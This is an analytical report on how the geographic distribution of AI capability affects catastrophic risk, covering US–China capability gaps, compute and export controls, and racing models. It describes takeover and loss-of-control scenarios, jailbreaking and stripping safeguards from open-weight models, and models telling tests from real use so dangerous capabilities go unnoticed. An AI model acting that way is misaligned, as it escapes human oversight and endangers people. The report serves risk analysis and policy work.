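# How the geographic distribution of AI capability affects catastrophic risk

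## Defining the question and the comparison

The geographic distribution of AI capability means which countries have the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and which have the means to build and use them. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the strongest general-purpose systems, which write software, analyse scientific data and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Most other countries buy access to these systems or download the ones that developers give away. This distribution may affect the chance of a catastrophe because close rivals may rush development, more people may gain dangerous abilities, or one country may gain more power than anyone can check. It may also matter much less than how capable the systems are and how well their makers control them.

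### Five things with five different maps

"AI capability" covers at least five things, and a country can have one without the others. The first is frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability reached anywhere at the time. The second is open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers learned in training that determine a model's behaviour) anyone can download, run and modify. The third is compute, the chips and processing power that developers use to train and run models. The fourth is skilled people. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) notes that large training runs are a hard engineering problem, so chips alone do not guarantee a powerful model. The fifth is everyday use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than half the population uses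 AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

How to measure the geographic distribution of AI capability depends on the risk being considered. A terrorist group needs access to a model but does not need a national chip industry. A government that wants to overtake the leading developer needs compute and engineers. Everyday use matters most for the risk that a society comes to depend on AI for its work and decisions.

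Countries are also a poor stand-in for actors, meaning the companies, governments, groups and individuals that hold a capability. Suppose three rival companies in California have equally strong models. Moving one to Beijing would change which government could restrain it, but there would still be three rivals. By contrast, an open-weight release by one company in one country makes the capability available in every country that has the hardware to run it. In this report, "spread" means an increase in the number of countries or actors that hold a given capability, and "concentration" means a decrease. The "capability gap" is the number of months since the leader reached the follower's current capability.

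### How capability crosses borders

A developer can sell access to a model while keeping the parameters on its own computers. It can then apply safeguards, which are measures that stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks or acting outside its permissions. Examples are training the model to refuse, filtering questions and answers, and closing abusers' accounts. Users sometimes get around these with specially written prompts, a practice called jailbreaking, but the developer can respond. After an open-weight release, the developer can no longer do so, because anyone with the parameters can retrain the model to stop refusing and nobody can recall the copies. Theft of the parameters has much the same effect. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest because the risks cross borders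 irreversibly and the safeguards are fairly easy to remove.

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. Ordinary paid access to the teacher may be enough to pass on some of its ability, even if nobody steals or releases its weights.

Export controls are laws that require a licence before certain goods or technology go abroad. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), by the US Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, traces the US controls on advanced computing chips to a rule the bureau released on 7 October 2022. In January 2026 the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chip exports to China and Macau from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. Under a further rule, in force since 19 November 2026, controls also depend on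 who uses the chips. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a licence requirement for chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Chips and their users can be in different countries, since a chip in Malaysia may serve a company in Shanghai. The same rule dropped an earlier control on exporting certain model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). US controls therefore apply mainly to hardware, while open release and distillation spread capability without moving any chips.

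### Two kinds of catastrophe

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) classifies a harm as catastrophic if it causes on the order of several million deaths or severely disrupts the global social and political order. Two kinds of event could cause harm on that scale, and they need separate treatment because the geographic distribution of AI capability may affect them differently.

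An AI takeover is an event in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. Chin describes a scenario in which a developer builds and deploys a system that is far more capable than people and has different goals from theirs. The system makes biological weapons and drones, and humanity dies out. Chin takes this scenario from a work of fiction and acknowledges that some readers will find its details unrealistic. A takeover need not kill anyone. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive and may even prosper but have no realistic way to regain influence over civilisation's direction.

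Loss of control is a broader term than takeover. It covers any case in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", the wording that *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts. Only cases in which regaining control is impossible can amount to takeover.

A human-caused catastrophe is mass harm that states, groups or individuals bring about with the help of AI. In Chin's biological scenario, a developer deploys a biological design tool, and a malicious actor uses it to help design and produce an infectious agent, then releases the agent. The tool may work exactly as its makers intended. Distribution matters at the second step because it affects who can obtain the tool. In the takeover scenario, it matters earlier because it affects who builds the system and how carefully they build it.

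### The comparison

Asking whether the present distribution is dangerous invites the question "compared with what?" An assessor has to name two worlds. Let *L* be the capability of the best model anywhere, let *A* and *B* be two distributions of capability, and let *C* be a catastrophe within a stated period. The effect of distribution is then

Δ(*L*) = P(*C* | *A*, *L*) − P(*C* | *B*, *L*).

In *A*, for example, developers in three countries are within two months of one another, while in *B* developers in one country lead everyone else by a year. The best model is equally capable in both. A positive Δ means that *A* is more dangerous, and a value near zero means that geography hardly matters at that level of capability. The assessor calculates Δ separately for takeover and human-caused catastrophe, since a distribution that lowers the risk of one may raise the risk of the other. The terms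 in Δ describe what would happen under each arrangement if other conditions were the same. Countries with strong AI industries also differ in wealth, alliances and law, so a raw comparison between them would include the effects of those differences.

Holding *L* fixed is the step that casual arguments most often miss. Spread and level have risen together, and Pilz and colleagues explain why with a short formal model. A developer's spending *i* buys a quantity of computation *f*ₕ(*i*), and algorithms turn that computation into performance:

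*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)).

Both functions improve over time as chips get cheaper and algorithms become more efficient. This lowers the spending needed for a given performance, so more actors can afford it (the access effect). Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test, for example, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The same improvements increase the performance a given budget buys, so the leaders advance too (the performance effect). In the model, a large investor reaches some capability X first, followed by a middling company and eventually an individual. By then the large investor has gone well beyond X.

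A comparison of this year with three years ago therefore compares a world with fewer holders and weaker models to a world with more holders and stronger ones. Write the old world as (*A*₀, *L*₀) and the new one as (*A*₁, *L*₁). The total change in risk splits in two:

P(*C* | *A*₁, *L*₁) − P(*C* | *A*₀, *L*₀) = [P(*C* | *A*₁, *L*₁) − P(*C* | *A*₀, *L*₁)] + [P(*C* | *A*₀, *L*₁) − P(*C* | *A*₀, *L*₀)].

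The first bracket is the effect of distribution at the new level, and the second is the effect of level alone. Suppose the risk rose from 2% to 6%, and the old distribution would have given 5% at the new level. Distribution then accounts for one percentage point of the rise and level for three. Attributing the whole rise to distribution would overstate its effect fourfold.

The answer can also change with *L*. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their better models for defence, for instance to find software flaws before attackers with weaker models exploit them. If so, the spread of an older capability becomes less dangerous as the frontier moves further ahead. They doubt that this works in every field, because in biotechnology a very capable model may still fail to find a cure for a biological agent that a weaker model helped to design.

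The comparison should fix the capability level but let the date vary, because distribution may itself alter how fast capability rises. The question is then how dangerous the world is when someone reaches *L*. If rivalry brings developers to *L* two years early, the two lost years of safety research count as part of the difference between *A* and *B*, so the comparison still includes one of rivalry's main effects. Some choices of *A* and *B* are unrealistic. In the model of Pilz and colleagues, large investors stay ahead unless performance hits a ceiling, so an equal spread of the very best models is a poor choice for *A*.

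### From distribution to harm

An uneven distribution of computer chips can affect catastrophic risk only by changing what people or AI systems do, whereas a pathogen kills people directly. The EA Forum's *Existential risk factor*, drawing on the philosopher Toby Ord, uses "risk factor" for anything that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, and "security factor" for anything that lowers it. Chin similarly classes geopolitical risk as second-order because the harm comes from conflict provoked by the race to develop AI, rather than from the use of AI itself.

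Each proposed route from distribution to catastrophe requires proof, at a minimum, that distribution changes some behaviour or condition and that this change alters the probability of catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that evidence for one step in a pathway does not automatically support the others. For example, proof that a rival's progress makes a company shorten its safety tests would not show whether the omitted tests would have caught anything.

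Racing, the most familiar of these links, means giving up safety effort to stay ahead of a rival or catch up with one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing raises the risk of takeover by making development faster and less cautious. A related link is pacing, the deliberate slowing of frontier development to gain time for safety work. A developer with a long lead has room to do this, though nothing obliges it to. Misuse depends on how many malicious or careless actors can get a dangerous capability. Loss of control may also depend on how many developers build dangerous systems, since each one adds another chance for a mistake. The distribution of capability could also lead to war if a state fears that a rival's AI will leave it defenceless and decides to strike first.

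Concentrating AI capability also carries risks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes an extreme in which almost all global power ends up with a single country, company or person, and argues that AI-controlled armed forces could make coups more likely. Having fewer holders of AI capability should therefore reduce the risk of misuse but increase the risks from concentrated power. War could follow from a wide gap in capability or from a narrow one that a state expects to widen. The sign of Δ is therefore an empirical question. People also disagree partly because they expect different things from the technology. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) associates worry about wider access with the view that AI is a powerful but normal technology, and worry about concentrated power and loss of control with the view that AI is on the way to superhuman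 autonomy.

### Five grades of evidence

The evidence on these links falls into five grades, ordered roughly from most to least direct. No grade is enough to determine Δ by itself, because nobody can observe the same world under two distributions.

Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses in which AI companies found criminals and state-associated groups using AI tools in cyber operations. Such cases show that this misuse can happen outside a laboratory, but not how often it happens or whether it would have happened anyway if fewer actors had had the capability. There are no completed cases of takeover or AI-aided mass killing to study.

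Controlled tests can isolate a cause, for example by giving the same task to people with and without a model's help. They provide good evidence about what a model can do, but much weaker evidence about what governments will do under pressure. They have also become harder to trust. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed.

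A formal model derives consequences from stated assumptions. It can show which assumptions a result depends on, but not whether those assumptions are true. In the simplest version of the model by Pilz and colleagues, every actor's spending stays constant. When they let the leaders' spending grow, as it has in reality, the gap between leaders and followers widens.

Historical analogies involve real mechanisms but different technology. Chin compares the biological scenario to the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people and infected 17 others. The sender had specialist knowledge and sophisticated equipment. The case shows that a person with the means may use them, but not how many more people would do so if AI supplied part of the expertise. Chin's parallel for sudden takeover, the 1973 Chilean coup, is even looser because people carried it out from start to finish.

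Expert judgement is often the only evidence about events without precedent. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Its 272 participants considered the centralisation of power among other risks. Such a study shows what informed people fear and how far they agree. However, they may agree because they have read the same papers, and even the contributors to Bengio and colleagues' report disagree about how severe AI risks are.

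## Measuring where AI capability is

Published estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese AI models use different measures and seem to contradict one another. The research organisation Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023. An evaluation by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), puts the lag at about eight months. Stanford University's annual AI Index gives a difference of 2.7% in March 2026 and describes the gap as largely closed, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). That percentage comes from people voting on which answer they prefer, whereas the estimates in months come from tests that models pass or fail.

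### What the estimates measure

Epoch's estimate rests on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023 scores about 126 and its GPT-5 of August 2025 scores 150. A plain average would be misleading because some tests are harder than others and few models have been run on all of them. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), explains that the index instead uses a statistical model that estimates a capability score for each AI model and, for each test, the difficulty (the capability needed to score 50%) and how steeply results rise with capability.

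To convert scores into months, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model available on each day and counts back to the last time the leading US model was no better, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The daily gaps range from four to 14 months. The longest was in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which was then 14 months old. The data end in December 2025, so the seven-month average describes recent history better than the present.

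CAISI uses a simpler relative of the same method. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

*p*ᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI gives equal weight to five fields: cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

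DeepSeek's own results had implied a lag of only two months. The choice of tests explains most of the disagreement. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI measured 90% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI keeps private, the scores were 44% and 78%. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or not, and many public tests are now too easy to separate the best models. CAISI fixed its list of tests before seeing any results, so it could not pick the ones that made the gap look large.

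CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the same pattern. Z.ai, a Beijing company, ranked its June 2026 model between two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus from April and May. CAISI judged it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier, in December 2025. GLM-5.2 matched the best American models in school-competition mathematics, but it scored 42% on PortBench, where Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 80%.

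Stanford's 2.7% comes from ratings of a different kind. Users see two answers to the same question, without knowing which model wrote which, and vote for the better one. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503, about 40 points above Dola-Seed-2.0, the best Chinese model. Expressing those 40 points as a percentage tells us very little, because the zero on such a scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing a single vote. The difference in points does have a meaning. On the usual scale, 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one, so users should prefer the American model's answer with probability

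1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−40/400)) ≈ 0.56.

People who ask everyday questions therefore notice little difference between the models, which helps predict which products they will choose. Their votes are a much weaker measure of ability on hard tasks, since two models that both answer an easy question well will split the votes even if one can solve much harder problems than the other. CAISI's scale also equates 400 points with tenfold odds, but of solving a task rather than winning a vote, and it places Opus 4.6 about 200 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro. The comparison is loose because the two scales measure different odds and the Chinese models differ, but it suggests that models voters rate almost equally can be further apart on hard tasks.

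The ratings also don't show a steadily closing gap. Caixin Global reports a difference of only 0.4% between DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o1 in February 2025, yet China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (October 2026) described a gap of around 3% as the lowest on record.

### From points to months

Epoch has also compared open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters to themselves. Between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average 8 ECI points below the frontier, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points. Epoch AI gives the corresponding lag as four months. This is puzzling at first sight. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, on Epoch AI's latest fit, and an earlier Epoch estimate was about 15. At those rates an 8-point gap should be worth more:

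8 ÷ 15 × 12 ≈ 6.4 months, and 8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9 months.

Most of the discrepancy comes from the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. ECI scores are estimates, so Epoch randomly resamples its benchmark data many times and recalculates the scores each time (bootstrapping). It counts an open-weight model as level with an older closed model if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. This rule is generous because a model that is probably weaker still passes unless the data clearly rule out a tie. When Epoch requires the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher, the average lag rises from four months to six.

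The rest comes from the difference between matching models by date and using the trend line. The best score stays flat between model releases and then jumps, so its record looks like a staircase. Matching by date means finding the step the follower has now reached. Using the trend line means drawing a straight line through the steps and finding when that line passed the follower's score.

The measured gap between Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, and the US frontier depends on the method. Kimi K3 scores 157.3 on Epoch AI's index. The US frontier stood at 156.2 until 5 March 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro raised it to 158.6, so matching by date gives a gap of 4.4 months. The trend line reached 157.3 around 10 February, which gives 5.1 months. Under the 5% rule, Kimi K3 would probably also count as level with GPT-5.4 Pro, because the error ranges of their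 scores overlap heavily. The gap would then be measured from the next US advance, GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, and would shrink to 2.8 months.

The estimated lag also depends on the index used. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, sets the weights of the tests in its Intelligence Index by hand and gives 58% of the weight to short coding problems and tasks in which a model acts as an agent. Using that index, scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind by date and 2.9 months behind by trend. In the same analysis, the estimates based on a provisional ECI score were 4.4 to 5.3 months by date and 6.1 months by trend.

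The better way of matching depends on the purpose. Dates show when somebody could first have used a capability, which matters to anyone preparing for its misuse. The trend line is less sensitive to the timing of individual releases, so it gives a better idea of the underlying gap, but it can hide a real change of pace. An assessor has to use the same method throughout a comparison. For example, Epoch AI's figures of seven months for China and four months for open-weight models use different rules for a tie. Because almost all leading Chinese models in the earlier data were open-weight, someone comparing the two figures might wrongly conclude that the gap had nearly halved in 2026. Using the 5% rule throughout, Epoch AI found an average open-weight lag of three months up to October 2025 and four months afterwards, a slight widening.

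These gaps all measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. The time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level has to be forecast, and it can be longer. Extending the Chinese trend line, scaling01 expected Chinese models to match Claude Mythos Preview by March 2027, 11 months after its launch, with a range of roughly nine to 14 months. The gap measured backward in the same analysis was about half as long.

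### Models held back from release

Every estimate so far dates a capability from a model's release, although the developer has it earlier. Suppose the leader reaches some capability and holds the model back for *d*ₗ months, while a follower later reaches the same capability and holds its model back for *d*ᶠ months. Then

true gap = gap between releases + *d*ₗ − *d*ᶠ.

If the leader and the follower wait equally long before releasing their models, the time between releases equals the true gap. If the releases are five months apart, but the leader tested its model for two months and the follower for half a month, the true gap is six and a half months.

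Mythos Preview illustrates the size of the effect. Anthropic made it available to selected partners on 7 April 2026, but its staff had been using some version since 24 February. scaling01 estimates its ECI score at 161. No publicly available model reached that level until GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, so an index of public models dates the capability two months too late. The analysis also suggests that American companies spend longer on safety testing than Chinese ones, which would make the published gaps too small by perhaps another month. Outsiders cannot check this because they also do not know what Chinese developers hold back.

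The best-supported recent estimates put Chinese models six to seven months behind American ones. In December 2026, 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* put the gap at six and a half months, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* put it at six to seven. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* projected that the gap could reach nine months, after the United States restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips abroad and American developers made their models harder to copy. It also reported Artificial Analysis index scores of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, so those scores do not show how much the gap had grown since the summer.

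### Chips and people

Compute is far more unevenly distributed than model scores. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and domestic production data to estimate that the United States has received 72% of the computing power of AI chips since 2022 and China about 10%, including the chips China makes itself. Ownership is similarly concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This figure is close to the US share only by coincidence, since it measures ownership rather than location and includes some compute in data centres abroad.

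Neither count shows who uses the chips, since companies also rent them abroad. Tom's Hardware relays a report that Z.ai postponed releases when it lost access to advanced chips, which suggests that rented compute has mattered to Chinese developers. Epoch's shares imply that the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, while 80,000 Hours gives roughly 16 times. Counting chips by owner instead of by location could explain part of the difference.

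Smuggling makes the Chinese total uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (each the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip) reached China illegally up to the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute, which implies some 1.3 million from other sources. If that remainder is right, smuggled chips make up 18% of the Chinese total at the low end of the range and 55% at the high end. Some of the evidence comes from trade statistics. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. This mismatch is consistent with large-scale smuggling but doesn't prove it, because trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons.

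Production figures better indicate where the distribution is heading. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. This comparison shows what China can so far build at one site with its own chips, but not how much capacity either country has in total.

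A sevenfold advantage in compute gives a lead of only about half a year because each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took. Followers can also learn from the leader. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American developers so closely. The compute gap more directly affects how many copies of a model a country can run at once. Two countries with equally good models would still differ greatly if one could run ten million copies and the other only one million.

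Skilled people are harder to assign to a country. 80,000 Hours notes that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and that more of them now stay there to work. Meanwhile, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to the AI Index, as reported by Caixin Global. Neither figure shows how many people can run a frontier training project, which is probably the most important number.

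### Beyond the United States and China

Analysts know much less about other countries, partly because most follow only the United States and China. If the United States has 72% of AI compute and China about 10%, all other countries share roughly 18%. France has the most visible independent developer, Mistral AI. Its Medium 3.5 model, from April 2026, scores 142.5 in Epoch AI's data, plus or minus about three points. That score roughly matches OpenAI's o1 from December 2024, so the model was about 13 to 16 months behind the US frontier, depending on how the models are matched. The United Arab Emirates has also trained its own models, but Falcon 2, a small model from May 2024, scored 109 when the frontier was at about 128.

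Whether Britain counts as sharing in a frontier developer depends on how Google DeepMind, which has large operations in London and California, is classified. Epoch AI listed DeepMind's Gemini models under both the United States and the United Kingdom in the data that ended in December 2025, but under the United States alone in the later comparison of open and closed models.

Some countries without frontier models hold essential parts of the supply chain. The AI Index counts 5,427 AI data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but they depend entirely on factories in Taiwan for their advanced chips. AI use can also be high in countries without frontier developers. Singapore has none, but its adoption rate for generative AI was 61%, above the general rate of 53% that Caixin Global reports.

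### Choosing a measure for each risk

The table gives a suitable measure for each link between distribution and catastrophe, with the most recent value.

| Link | What to measure | Recent value |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | Distance between the closest rival developers, and what they believe it to be | Less than one ECI point between the best models of Anthropic and OpenAI, August 2026 |
| Pacing | Lead over the nearest rival that would not slow down, corrected for release delays | About six to seven months over China, before correction |
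| Misuse | Ability of the best open-weight model at the dangerous task in question | Differs by field |
| Loss of control | Number of developers above a given capability | Eight above 155 ECI points, August 2026 |
| War | Compute that each state can use, and how fast it will grow | Huawei under 4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 |
| Concentrated power | Ownership of compute and of the best models | Five companies with 71% of compute, end of 2025 |

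The entry for racing shows how national averages can mislead. In August 2026 the best Chinese model was about five points behind the frontier, while two companies in San Francisco were almost level. For loss of control, counting the developers above a fixed score in Epoch AI's data tracks how widely a given capability has spread. GPT-5.2 Pro was the first model above 155 points, in December 2025. By mid-August 2026 five American and three Chinese developers had passed that mark, two of them by so little that measurement error could reverse the result. The frontier had by then risen to 162.

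Perceptions of AI capability need to be measured separately, because they can change behaviour even when they are wrong. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans who fear Chinese progress often mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capability and single examples for the whole field. A large pool of engineers or an impressive robot factory may not bring China any closer to the frontier in general-purpose models.

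Similarly, models that tie in user ratings can differ in dangerous capability. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the day after Kimi K3's release and relied heavily on rankings by Arena, which collects users' votes. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly below the frontier at offensive cyber tasks. A model that trails overall may also be closer to the frontier in one dangerous field. GLM-5.2, for example, was six months behind in general but only about four months behind in cyber security.

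The timing of the Axios article was also a problem, because a follower's gap is smallest on the day it releases a model and grows until its next release. Estimates from launch week therefore nearly always understate the gap. Kimi K3 fell from third on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026 to ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

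## Testing whether close rivals make developers less careful

A lead of six or seven months over China matters for safety only if developers behave differently when a rival is close. The usual argument that they do is that safety work takes time, and a developer that fears being overtaken has less time to spare. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this argument into a mathematical model, which later researchers have extended and partly corrected.

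### A race in which caution costs speed

In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk depends only on the winner's precautions.

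Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with enmity 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by *g*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *g*. Winning in that way is worth almost *s* − *g* to the follower, because that is its chance of avoiding a disaster. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower therefore overtakes if

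*s* − *g* > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *g* ÷ *e*.

The leader can be as safe as *g* ÷ *e* without provoking the follower, but no safer. Since safety cannot exceed 1, the leader chooses

*s* = min(1, *g* ÷ *e*),

which is the result that Armstrong and colleagues give. With enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. Suppose the leader tried 0.3 instead. The follower could then win with a safety level just under 0.2, which is worth more to it than the 0.15 it would get from the leader's victory. A lead of 0.3 allows safety of 0.6, and with a lead of 0.5 or more the leader takes every precaution.

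One unit of lead is the ground that a team loses by moving from no precautions to complete ones. Suppose enmity is 0.5. If complete precautions took ten months, a lead of six and a half months would equal 0.65, which is enough for full safety. If they took three years, the same lead would equal 0.18 and allow a safety level of only 0.36. Nobody has measured how long complete precautions would take or how much enmity there is between developers, so the formula gives the direction of the effect but not its size.

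### More teams and more information

The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and an upper limit μ. Recklessness can decide the race when μ is small, because the teams are closely matched, but ability usually decides it when μ is large. The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 0.5.

| What each team knows | μ = 0.5, two teams | μ = 0.5, three teams | μ = 4, two teams | μ = 4, three teams |
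|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 78% | 81% | 5% | 3% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 75% | 12% | 17% |

A third team usually adds danger. When capabilities are public, the winner's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, and the average distance between the best two teams shrinks from μ ÷ 3 with two teams to μ ÷ 4 with three. A third team reduces danger only when each team knows just its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take large risks, because strong ones expect to win anyway, and a weak team is less likely to come first when there are more teams.

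Information about capability also has a mixed effect. Teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, are always the safest, because none of them can tell that it is in a close race. Publishing every team's capability makes the race less dangerous in the left half of the table than if teams knew only their own, but more dangerous in the right half. Frontier developers are probably closest to the bottom row, because they test one another's released models within days, although they cannot see what rivals have not released.

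### Luck and desperate followers

The highest score always wins in this model, which makes even a tiny advantage worth a great deal of danger. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace that certainty with a probability. If one country's score is higher than the other's by *k*, it wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*mk*)),

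where *m* is the race's "decisiveness". With a score advantage of 0.1, a country wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6 and 99% if *m* is 50. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners gains a country little, so both countries take more care. As *m* grows without limit, the formula of Armstrong and colleagues returns.

This change also affects whether public or private knowledge of capabilities is safer. In a worked example with high enmity (0.9), public knowledge is safer when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. Countries compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability and harder when they learn they are close. The second effect outweighs the first only when decisiveness is high.

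Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a version in which the loser, as well as the winner, can cause a disaster by testing dangerous systems during the race. Each side then controls only part of the total risk, so it benefits less from its own caution and spends less on safety. This version fits frontier AI better, since several companies run powerful systems at the same time.

A wide gap between rivals can be more dangerous than a narrow one. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two countries that repeatedly choose between deploying a risky technology immediately and waiting until they understand it better. If the follower is weak or only moderately hostile, it waits until it has caught up, so a close race is more dangerous. But a capable and very hostile follower gambles on early deployment while it is behind. The shared risk falls once it catches up, because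 it can then compete without gambling.

This reversal depends on the follower having a real chance to win from behind. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the follower loses that chance once the leader is far enough ahead, so a longer lead never makes matters worse. Whether a longer American lead would make China more careful or more reckless therefore depends partly on whether a Chinese developer could gain a decisive advantage by deploying a weaker system first. Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer does not always reduce the overall risk, because countries may then deploy versions they otherwise would not have deployed.

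### Simulated races

Real people may not behave as the formulas assume. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, report on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about developing advanced AI. The sessions took place between September 2020 and July 2024, and most had eight to 12 players. At least 39 included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

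The players form four teams, representing two governments and two technology companies. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, such as negotiating a treaty or stealing a rival's research, and divides its research effort among projects, which can include safety. It may keep these choices secret. The facilitator then resolves all the teams' actions together. When a team deploys the most advanced AI, a dice roll helps decide whether the system is safe.

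When all research was public, the companies almost always raced one another. They told governments that safety was important but often neglected it in their own projects until near the end. In almost every session, the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the option to wait over safety concerns, and no team ever took it. In the few sessions where teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, somebody usually broke the agreement.

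These results show how easily well-informed people fall into racing, but the game's design encouraged it. The rules set victory conditions, and teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, when waiting meant not deploying at all. The evidence comes from the recollections of three facilitators, who also designed the game and co-wrote the paper. They had filled in written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. No group of players faced distant rivals for comparison, so the sessions cannot show how much of the carelessness came from having close rivals.

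### What developers have done

Anthropic is the best-documented case of a real developer relaxing a promise because of its rivals. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026.

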